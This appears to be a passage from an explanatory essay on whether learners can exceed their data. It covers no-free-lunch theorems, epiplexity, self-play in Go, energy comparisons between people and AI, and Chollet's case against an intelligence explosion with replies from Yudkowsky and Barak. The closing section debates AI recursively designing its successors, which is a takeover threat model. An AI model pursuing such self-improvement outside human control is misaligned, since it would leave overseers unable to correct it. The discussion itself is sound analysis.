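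### Equal weights

These averages treat all 256 rules as equally likely, which is the same as choosing each bowl's label by tossing a fair coin. Earlier tosses of a fair coin don't help predict later ones. Rao, Gordon and Spears accepted Schaffer's proof in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), but replied that this way of adding up performance matters only in a uniformly random universe. Nobody could learn anything in such a universe, so all learners would tie.

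Other weights give other results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all bowls taste alike, with all-T and all-N equally likely, and a 50% chance that a coin toss settles each bowl separately. The probability that all bowls are alike and the first six are N is 1/4. The probability that coin tosses settle the bowls and the first six are N is 1/128. After six Ns, the odds are 32 to 1 that all bowls are alike, so the pattern-follower is right about 98.5% of the time and the contrarian about 1.5%.

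Real data have patterns too, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this by compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Patterned data fit into a shorter file. Random data almost never do, because there are far fewer short files than long ones. At most one random string in 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, can shrink by 100 bits. They used trained neural networks to compress the correct labels of image collections and various tables. Even with the size of the compressed network included, most of the label sets shrank by far more than random labels plausibly could.

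They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Untrained language models with random parameters already favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. A preference for simple patterns seems to work across very different subjects.

Wolpert replies that unequal weights help a learner only if they favour the functions on which that learner does well, and that pure reasoning cannot rule out a world in which a contrarian learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert gives no reason to assign any particular probabilities to possible worlds, let alone equal ones. They accept a weaker claim, that for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. Every such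 learner therefore needs a bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

So a learner must be given a bias, but the bias need not contain as much information as the learner acquires. A preference for short explanations, for example, takes little space to write down and helps in learning about photographs, airline delays and grammar.

*A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (AIhub, 2021) describes an exact conservation law for kernel regression, a method that predicts new cases from their similarity to the training examples. The method treats every function as a mixture of basic patterns. Each pattern has a learnability between 0 and 1, and the learnabilities always add up to the number of training examples. Results can still differ enormously depending on the kernel, which is the measure of similarity. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the true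 function mixes 20 patterns. A kernel that concentrates learnability on those 20 can learn the function almost perfectly, while one that spreads it evenly over a million patterns learns only 0.01% of each.

### The search for a search

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), the intelligent-design advocate Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks quantify the bias. They compare a blind search, which succeeds with probability p, with an assisted search, which succeeds with probability q, and define the "active information" in the assistance as log₂(q/p) bits. If one key in 1,024 opens a lock and there is time to try only one, a blind search succeeds with probability 1/1,024. A hint that raises the chance to one half provides log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

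Dembski and Marks then ask how anyone would find the assisted search. Suppose someone picks a search method at random, and the possible methods have an average success rate of p. At most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or better, because a larger fraction would push the average above p. In the example, no more than one method in 512 is as good as the hint. Finding a good method by chance therefore requires at least as many bits as the method saves. Dembski and Marks conclude that evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs through random variation and selection, only use information that their programmers put in.

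The inequality is correct, but the random draw is the same kind of assumption as equal weights. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already answered an earlier version of Dembski's argument in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007). If all fitness landscapes were equally likely, changing one letter of a working genome would be as destructive as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Real organisms survive most mutations, so their landscapes are much smoother than this assumption implies. Wolpert also denies that the no-free-lunch theorems are an argument for assuming a uniform distribution, which serves only as a tool for proving other results.

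Active information also doesn't have to come from an earlier source. It measures how much better a method does than chance, and the calculation doesn't show that the same bits existed elsewhere beforehand. For example, a river reaches the sea far more reliably than a randomly wandering drop of water would. By this measure, gravity gives the river a great deal of active information, even though no one supplied the sea's location.

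### Questioning an uninformed witness

The data processing inequality needs no assumption about which worlds are likely. Let W be an unknown fact, X some data about it, and Y anything that a person or machine computes from X without consulting W again. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a getaway car's number plate ends in two random digits and a witness saw only the first. The two digits together hold 6.64 bits, and the witness has 3.32 of them. No interview technique or software can extract the rest.

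Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proved a version for individual objects instead of averages, and wrote, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" This version uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short fixed program can print them given the number of digits. Specifying that number takes about 30 bits by the formula in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

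For any computable process f, two inequalities hold, where c is a constant that does not depend on x or y:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f) + c

A process can therefore add no more bits of information than the length of its own program, plus a constant. Random guessing adds little, because the probability of gaining d bits by chance shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵈ.

Let x be a model's training data, f the training program and y some fact about the world. Up to the constant, the trained model cannot contain more information about y than the data and the program supplied, so the strong claim is a theorem for facts of this kind.

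By the same mathematics, a proof adds almost no information in this sense, because the axioms of arithmetic already determine every theorem that follows from them. That includes the proofs that AI systems found in 2026. The product of two large primes also determines both primes, so telling them to someone who has the product adds no information, although it may save an enormous amount of computing. Levin notes that the paper mostly leaves out the speed of computation. Shannon's measure leaves it out too, and neither measure distinguishes meaningful from meaningless information.

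### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, rebuilt the definitions around a learner that cannot compute for ever. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a time limit, T.
2. Consider every program P that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to each possible data set X.
3. Score each program by its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions: |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].
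4. Take the program with the lowest score, P\*. Its length is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P\*|. The other part of the score is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which is whatever still looks random.

A repeating 010101 has little entropy or epiplexity, while English text has both. A long run of coin tosses has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that assigns every outcome the same probability.

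With these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though cryptography relies on them.) If a 256-bit key produces a million bits of output, the output contains at most 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but nearly a million for a learner with limited time. The new bits are all noise, however, and the epiplexity stays close to zero.

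Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata as a case in which structure appears. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the rule, since three cells have eight possible combinations. They ran three such rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

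| Rule | Behaviour | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Near-perfect prediction almost at once, with little epiplexity |
| 30 | Chaotic | Nothing, so all the output looked random |
| 54 | Complex but partly regular | Steady improvement with more computation, and high epiplexity |

The three programs are equally short and used the same amount of computation to generate the data, yet only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Finzi and colleagues estimated this amount from the training curve, which tracks the number of bits a model needs to encode each new piece of data. The area between the curve and its final level approximates the number of bits the model has learned. The curve stays flat for noise and drops at once for a trivial pattern, so the area is small in both cases. This method is a heuristic. A slower, more rigorous method usually gave estimates several times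 smaller but ranked data sets in much the same order.

A second experiment with rule 54 helps explain why models learn the extra structure. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, probably by learning the moving shapes that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The more elaborate knowledge of shapes had made up for computation that models with smaller budgets could not do.

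A model can also learn a skill that the process behind its data never used. The author of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple example of this. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model saw the table with some entries missing. The model learned to infer the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program never had to do.

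The order of the data also matters, even though the data contain the same information in either order under Shannon's theory. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because inferring the moves from the position is less straightforward than working out the position from the moves. The harder order produced more epiplexity. After further training, models trained on the two orders did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were much better at judging which side was ahead.

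Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, but that structure may be irrelevant to a given task. The theory is also incomplete. Assuming that certain functions are hard to invert, Finzi and colleagues proved that there are data whose epiplexity grows with their length, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how far a learner's best program can exceed the program that produced its data, but they haven't proved it.

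*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose and generate training data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies it to physics, where simulating particle collisions turns structure that is only implicit in the equations into a form a learner can use.

### The rules of Go

The board game Go shows how far computation alone can take a learner. Its rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would have nothing to learn. But no real player can check all of the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷² ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty spaces on the board's 361 points.

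*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a system that started with a neural network of random parameters and no human games. For each position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used this output to look several moves ahead and chose better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search program's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

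The finished network contains little more information, by Kolmogorov's measure, than the rules, the training program and the random numbers it used. But someone who had only those would have to repeat the training to play as well. Finzi and colleagues make the same argument about AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess this way. Its parameters store megabytes of strategy that no human teacher supplied.

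The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule this out. Wolpert and William Macready proved in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that in self-play some methods beat others even when performance is averaged over all possible problems, as it is in those theorems.

But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules score every finished game without error. A language model that sets itself history questions has no equally reliable way to check its answers. Practice material can also be too easy or too hard. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model improves on its own data only while those data contain structure it has not yet learned but can learn. Trivial exercises contain no such structure, and the model cannot distinguish exercises far beyond its ability from noise.

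### Students who beat their teachers

Models can also outperform the people who produced their training data, without playing against themselves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games between players rated up to 1,000 (roughly beginner level). The model played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

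The effect works much like a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, but they often agree on the good move. If 101 players each choose correctly 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Real players share some of their mistakes, which limits the gain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,500, and it did not surpass those players. The researchers attributed this to a lack of diversity in the data.

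The data processing inequality limits a model to the information in the whole data set, not to what any one contributor knew. A medical model might combine a side effect noted by one doctor with a dosage recorded by another. The claim that a model cannot know more than its teachers is therefore true, at most, of all the teachers together. Even then, it applies only to facts that cannot be settled without their records, not to what a learner can work out by computing.

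Burns and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* when they trained GPT-4 on the answers, including the mistakes, of a weaker model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the trained model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5. This is weaker evidence that a student can learn more than its teacher knows, because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from its original training text and the weaker model's answers mostly showed it which task to do.

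### What still takes an observation

Self-play would never reveal the second digit on a getaway car's number plate. But as Takahashi and Hayashi note, a learner that acts can influence the data it receives, so choosing better experiments may raise the limit on what it can learn.

Some questions cannot be settled without acting on the world. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye imagines a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected, and argues that it would still have to leave the room to learn certain causes. Suppose people who take a vitamin are healthier than those who do not. The vitamin may improve health, or healthy people may be more likely to take vitamins. If the records show only who took it and who was healthy, both explanations fit equally well, and more records of the same kind do not help. A trial that assigns the vitamin by coin toss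 can distinguish between the two explanations.

Raye adds that most traces of the past no longer exist, and that chaotic systems such as the weather amplify small measurement errors. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, predicting ten days further ahead would require initial measurements 32 times as precise. A better model of the atmosphere could reduce other errors, but it would not reduce the need for those measurements.

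Pure computation has limits in mathematics as well. Levin proposes as a physical principle that all mathematical publications together contain almost no information about the complete list of true arithmetical statements shorter than ten billion symbols. A computer could find proofs of many individual statements, but no single program can produce the complete list for every length limit.

Intelligence can still reduce the number of observations needed to solve a problem. Suppose one of 1,024 components in a chain has failed, and a test at any point shows whether the fault lies before or after it. An engineer who checks the components in order needs about 512 tests on average, while one who always tests the middle of the remaining stretch needs ten. No strategy can guarantee finding the fault in fewer than ten tests, because locating it takes ten bits of information and each test gives at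 most one.

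## The view that people and AI cost about the same once everything is counted

At an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI answered a question about AI's energy use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said a person needs 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, "before you get smart". He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who had to learn to avoid predators and do science before anyone alive today could exist.

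This argument depends on which energy uses are counted, not on a theorem about heat or information. Altman, quoted by Tom's Hardware, complained that critics compare the energy used to train a whole model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. That comparison does leave out the energy used in raising the person. A fairer method compares training with upbringing, and the energy an AI uses per answer with the energy a person uses. Altman preferred the comparison per answer, and guessed that AI has "probably" caught up with people on that measure.

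Altman did not say that the two costs are equal, but a conservation law would require them to be at least roughly equal for the same results under any reasonable accounting boundary. Readers can check whether they are, because the calculations are short and most of the inputs are public.

### Twenty years of food

Over twenty years, or about 175,000 hours, a brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh, a million watt-hours), and a whole body at 100 watts uses 17.5 MWh. Altman spoke of food, which fuels the whole body, so 17.5 MWh fits his remark better. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, also uses 100 watts, because the entire body may help gather the information a person learns from.

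On that basis, Olin-Ammentorp finds that a person uses about 22 MWh in 25 years of life, as much energy as it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters. Altman's comparison can therefore be a tie, but only for a model that is small by current standards. People can also learn a little at a time, and a pupil's body uses 100 watt-hours during an hour's lesson. Developers still lack an efficient way to update only the relevant parts of a large model, according to Olin-Ammentorp, and the usual training methods adjust all its parameters.

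Raising a child takes household electricity as well as food. The average US household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Epoch AI. With 2.5 people to a household, each person's share over 20 years is 84 megawatt-hours (MWh), and adding food brings the total to about 102 MWh.

Schools, hospitals, farms and roads use energy too. The simplest way to include this energy is to divide the country's total energy use equally among its people. Using the national total and population that Epoch AI cites, this comes to about 81 MWh per American per year, or 1,620 MWh over 20 years, which is more than 90 times the energy in the food. This is a very generous estimate, since it assigns even a toddler an equal share of the energy used by aeroplanes, steelworks and data centres. A child in a poorer country can grow up just as clever on a small fraction of that energy.

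### The energy of a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the energy they use for training, and no regulation requires data centres to disclose their consumption, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman*. Outsiders therefore have to estimate it. Epoch AI did this for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025:

1. Training took about 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each of which can draw up to 700 watts.
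2. Multiplying by 2.03 adds the rest of the computing equipment, and multiplying by 1.2 adds cooling and power conversion.
3. Average power during training is about three quarters of the peak, so the last step is to multiply by 0.75.

The result is about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a billion watt-hours). That is the energy in the food that almost 18,000 people would eat from birth to age 20. On the widest boundary, which counts an equal share of all US energy use for each person, it would cover about 190 people to the same age.

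Even that comparison slightly favours AI, because the US total includes the fuel that power stations burn, while the 310 GWh covers only electricity. Gas turbines, which powered much of the Grok 4 training, burn two or three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity they produce.

The estimate has a wide margin of error because it relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, but it seems roughly right. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest known training run up to August 2026 at over 100 megawatts. At 100 megawatts, a run would use 310 GWh in a little over four months.

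Newer models may have needed more energy. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The number of chips isn't enough to calculate the energy used without the length of the run.

A more serious omission is the work before the final training run, when developers try out ideas and build models that they abandon or never release. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use for research and development. If the same is true of xAI, and energy use is proportional to computation, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,240 GWh. On the widest boundary, that is enough energy to raise about 770 Americans.

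Energy is also a small part of the financial cost. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At its assumed electricity prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 310 GWh costs between $25 million and $62 million. Most of the rest is the cost of using the chips.

Training a frontier model costs more than raising a person whichever of these boundaries is used, but the developer can then run thousands of copies of the model at once.

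### Dividing by the number of uses

Amortisation means spreading a one-time cost over all the uses it makes possible. For a model that answers N requests in its working life,

energy per request = (development energy) / N + (energy to run the request)

ChatGPT reportedly handles 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 answered all of them for a year and was then retired. It would answer about 910 billion requests, and training would add 0.34 watt-hours to each. If development used four times as much energy as the final training run, the share would be 1.4 watt-hours. For a model with the same training energy but only a million requests a day, training would add about 850 watt-hours to each.

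N is much smaller for a person. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total, so the 17.5 MWh of food eaten in childhood adds about 220 watt-hours to each hour of work.

Copying therefore makes Altman's case stronger than his remark did, but only for models that many people use. If each of ChatGPT's daily requests replaced one minute of human work, together they would replace about 5 million eight-hour working days every day. The energy of 18,000 upbringings, or even 70,000, is small by comparison.

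### One answer against one answer

People talk at about 200 words a minute, and a brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, so Olin-Ammentorp puts the brain's energy use at 6 joules a word. This figure includes all of the brain's energy, even what it uses for breathing and sight, because a speaker can't switch those off. A spoken reply of 150 words takes 45 seconds and uses 900 joules, or 0.25 watt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp compared the human figure with public benchmarks of 12 language models, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used distinctly less energy per word.

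That result depends on batching, in which a chip handles requests from many users together. The chip has to move the model's parameters out of memory for each step of the calculation, and one such movement can serve the whole batch. Olin-Ammentorp's approximation for the energy per token is

E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for moving the parameters and m is the energy that each request adds. If k were 50 times m, a request on its own would need 51 units of energy, while each request in a batch of 50 would need 2. Larger batches make users wait longer. A brain holds one conversation at a time and pays no such penalty, so someone running a large model for a single user could lose most of the advantage.

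Several companies and research groups have published figures for the energy used by a whole request. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, give 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025. This includes the energy used by AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for higher demand, and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training.

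On this evidence, the brain's 0.25 watt-hours and Gemini's 0.24 are practically equal. But a year earlier, Google's median prompt used about 8 watt-hours, 33 times as much, while the brain's power was the same. Engineers reduced Gemini's figure with better models, software and chips, which they could not have done if a law fixed the ratio between the brain's energy use and Gemini's.

Altman's own figure is 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query. The passage, which Willison (2025) reproduces, gives no boundary.

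In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modelled large servers in heavy use, including data-centre overheads. Their bottom-up estimate was a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.60. Mytton explains in *Energy use of AI inference* that these figures assume a typical answer of 300 tokens. When a model reasons at length before it answers, a typical output is 5,000 tokens and the median rises to 3.91 watt-hours.

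Medians also don't show how much energy the most energy-intensive queries use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion standard queries use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 watt-hours each, which is more than twice their median. If one query in ten needs long reasoning, the average rises to about 1.7 watt-hours. Companies that publish only a median don't give readers the average they need to calculate total consumption.

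Ostrovsky's estimate covers the most energy use of the group. It puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The University of Rhode Island's AI lab estimated just over 18 watt-hours for an average GPT-5 query, according to Tom's Hardware. Oviedo and colleagues found that well-known estimates that ignore how companies actually run their models were 4 to 20 times too high. Dividing the Rhode Island figure by 20 would bring it to about 0.9 watt-hours.

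All these studies measure energy per request, not the quality of the answers, and the energy people use varies even more. A speaker needed 45 seconds to produce the 150 words, but a person who takes ten minutes to write them uses 3.3 watt-hours of brain energy, or 16.7 for the whole body. The whole-body figure is about 70 times the energy of the median Gemini prompt. If the person has to spend the same ten minutes checking the AI's answer for mistakes, using the AI saves no energy.

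### A day's work with an agent

A coding agent responds to a single instruction by planning the job, writing and running programs, reading the results and trying again. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* records climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's eight weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 runs of the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens and used about 170 kilowatt-hours of data-centre electricity. Each prompt therefore used around 150 watt-hours on average, some 600 times the median Gemini figure.

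The token counts come from complete logs, but the conversion to energy is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't publish the energy its models use per token. About 96% of the tokens were the agent's own earlier work, which it reread at each step. Hausfather assumed that rereading a token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, in line with the prices AI companies charge. Other assumptions and methods gave totals between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours.

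Hausfather's sessions often involved large data analyses with several agents working in parallel, and the median session used about 600 watt-hours. Hausfather cites Simon Couch's estimate of 41 watt-hours for the median of much lighter sessions.

Over a year, use at this rate would come to about 1.1 MWh, somewhat more than the 0.88 MWh that a 100-watt body needs. Whether the agent was less efficient than a person depends on how much it got done. A 600-watt-hour session uses as much energy as a whole body does in six hours of work, or a brain alone in thirty. If the agent finished in one session what would have taken Hausfather a week, it used far less energy than he would have, but if someone had to throw the program away, that energy was wasted. Mytton argues for measuring energy per completed task, because one request can now mean anything from a short reply to a long chain of work.

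### A hundred billion ancestors

Including Altman's 100 billion people makes the human energy total far larger. If they lived 30 years on average (a guess, since many died as children) and used 100 watts each, they consumed about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ watt-hours of food energy, enough to train Grok 4 more than 8 million times.

Ajeya Cotra had already counted evolution's computation for a different purpose. In 2020, while a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, she wrote a draft report forecasting when developers could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. One was the computation in a human lifetime of learning. The largest was the computation done by evolution, in case developers had to repeat its whole search for intelligence.

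To estimate the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the number of animals alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny creatures such as worms, by the computation their nervous systems perform each second. Multiplying that by the roughly one billion years since the first neurons gave about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in the forecast. By Ostrovsky's figure, recent frontier models take around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a million billion times less. Developers have built systems that prove major theorems using far less computation than the evolution anchor.

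They could do so partly because they didn't start from nothing. Ostrovsky describes the training data of modern language models as a significant share of all the text on the internet. That text contains much of what the 100 billion people learned about predators, science and everything else. Human history is therefore an input to AI as well as to people, and it is inconsistent to count it only for people.

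An AI model also depends on evolution, because the people who wrote its training text and the engineers who designed its network had evolved brains. This applies even if, as someone could reply on Altman's behalf, a baby inherits a brain shaped by evolution while a neural network starts as random numbers.

If the energy used throughout human history is counted for both people and AI, their totals are almost the same. Adding 2.6 × 10¹² MWh to both the 310,000 MWh for Grok 4 and the 17.5 MWh for a person gives totals that differ by about one part in 8 million. A pocket calculator would have almost the same total, because its designers had ancestors too, so this method can't be used to distinguish between any two products of civilisation.

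The energy that went into human history has also already been spent, and raising one more child or training one more model doesn't require spending it again. For any decision about what to do next, the comparison is therefore between the food and schools a person needs and the chips and electricity a model needs.

### Costs that AI does not save

Wong (2026), in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*, objects to the comparison itself. Wong writes that living a life means struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering in search of wonder and beauty, and that likening this to developing a product shows that the industry has lost touch with what being human means.

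The objection is moral, but the accounting is also mistaken, because it treats the energy used to raise and support a person as energy spent on their work. People use that energy whether or not AI does the work. If a company gives a translator's work to a model, the translator still eats and heats a home, and the world's energy use rises by whatever the model uses.

AI can save only the energy that a person uses because of the work, and thinking uses very little extra energy. If mental effort adds 5% to the brain's 20 watts, in line with the review by Jamadar and colleagues, it uses one extra watt. Ten minutes of hard thought then takes 0.17 watt-hours, less than the median Gemini prompt. The person's equipment uses more. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, so ten minutes at the keyboard uses over 8 watt-hours, enough for more than 30 such prompts. A 600-watt-hour agent session would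 save energy only if it replaced more than about 12 hours of laptop use and the owner actually switched the laptop off.

The objection still leaves some human energy use in the comparison. Medical schools exist to produce doctors, and a country that needed fewer radiologists could train fewer and save the energy. The comparison should include the energy used for that training, but not the energy in 20 years of meals. The same reasoning should apply to AI. The energy used to train a model matters when a developer is deciding whether to build it, but not when a user is deciding whether to send one more prompt to a model that already exists.

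So the right boundary depends on the question, and neither choice gives a fixed ratio between people and AI. A comparison of how efficiently brains and machines turn energy into answers should count the whole body and a share of training, while an estimate of whether AI will raise the world's energy use should count only what changes.

The table applies each boundary in turn. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a written answer takes a person ten minutes, a career lasts 40 years at 2,000 hours a year, and one agent session does a full day's work. The rows that use all US energy make an uneven comparison, because the AI side leaves out the energy used by the factories that make the chips and by the people who build the models over their lives.

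| What each side includes | Person | AI | AI's energy relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain to age 20; final training of Grok 4 | 3.5 MWh | 310,000 MWh | 88,000 times |
| Whole body to age 20; final training | 17.5 MWh | 310,000 MWh | 18,000 times |
| Food and home electricity to age 20; final training | 102 MWh | 310,000 MWh | 3,000 times |
| Equal share of all US energy to age 20; final training | 1,620 MWh | 310,000 MWh | 190 times |
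| Equal share of all US energy to age 20; training and experiments | 1,620 MWh | 1,240,000 MWh or more | at least 770 times |
| Spoken answer, brain only; median Gemini prompt | 0.25 Wh | 0.24 Wh | about equal |
| Written answer, whole body; median Gemini prompt | 16.7 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 1/70 |
| Written answer, with a share of food from birth to age 60; free-chatbot message with a share of development | 110 Wh | 0.6 Wh | 1/180 |
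| Written answer, with a share of all US energy from birth to age 60; the same message | 10,100 Wh | 0.6 Wh | 1/17,000 |
| Written answer, extra mental effort only; median Gemini prompt | 0.17 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 1.4 times |
| Eight-hour day, whole body; Hausfather's median agent session | 800 Wh | 600 Wh | 3/4 |
| Eight-hour day, extra mental effort only; the same session | 8 Wh | 600 Wh | 75 times |
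| All of human history, charged to both | 2.6 × 10¹² MWh | 2.6 × 10¹² MWh | equal |

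## The view that intelligence belongs to communities

Altman counted 100 billion ancestors as part of what it takes to produce a person. On the community view, those ancestors also supply most of what a person can do, because problem-solving power lies mainly in accumulated culture, institutions and the division of labour, and a single mind adds very little. If so, it is a mistake to compare an AI model with one person, because work such as designing better AI is done by a whole civilisation, and the model would have to match that civilisation to do it.

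### Chollet's argument

François Chollet made this case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before proposing his definition of intelligence. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that such a process is possible, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument has six steps:

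1. Intelligence always suits particular problems. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a method that does well on every problem.
2. A brain needs a suitable body, environment and upbringing. Children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to other people.
3. Exceptional brains do not bring exceptional power. People with very high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives and leave the great open problems unsolved, so the environment must be holding people back, not the brain.
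4. Most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. Only civilisation as a whole can build a superhuman AI.
5. That AI would be one more contributor to civilisation. It could no more design its own successor alone than a person could.
6. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time, and progress has been roughly linear. Bottlenecks and the difficulty of coordinating many parts absorb the gains.

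The theorems in the opening step give the argument little support, since they average over worlds in which nobody could learn anything. Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias to show how a method can be general in a world with patterns. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. The rule starts with no knowledge of the coin and can learn any bias. A person is more general, because they would also notice if the coin alternated between heads and tails. Generality comes in degrees, and Chollet gives no reason to think that people have reached the highest degree.

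The point about high IQs rests only on comparisons among people, whose brains are nearly the same size and design. Yudkowsky asks why the same reasoning would not rule out a Moon landing, since the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket. Chollet could answer that culture took people to the Moon, but chimpanzees cannot absorb that culture, so the brain must matter too.

The argument depends most on the claim that an AI could not design its successor alone. That claim needs a premise such as "no single system can get much further than civilisation has", which is false in at least one field, the game of Go. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no player could reinvent it alone and then beat professionals. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days. Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated on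 an online forum under the guidance of four strong players. The game shows that a crowd can be weaker than one good player, which Yudkowsky blames on the slowness of human speech. It does not show what a mind could do without culture, because Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents.

Chollet's claim of linear progress is hard to test without a unit of progress. Yudkowsky points out that world economic output has grown exponentially, but he broadly agrees that recent science has not sped up and attributes this to bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has accelerated, because each advance supplies tools for the next. Barak accepts the community view but still expects large gains, because simulating a larger population of merely average people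 at higher speed would hasten discovery.

### Waiting for cells and colliders

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published the same year on the website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly shares Chollet's doubts about general intelligence and also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. Like Raye, who imagined a superintelligence sealed in a room, Kelly argues that some questions need experiments, and he stresses how slow these are. Experiments on ageing cells take months or years because cells work at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out.

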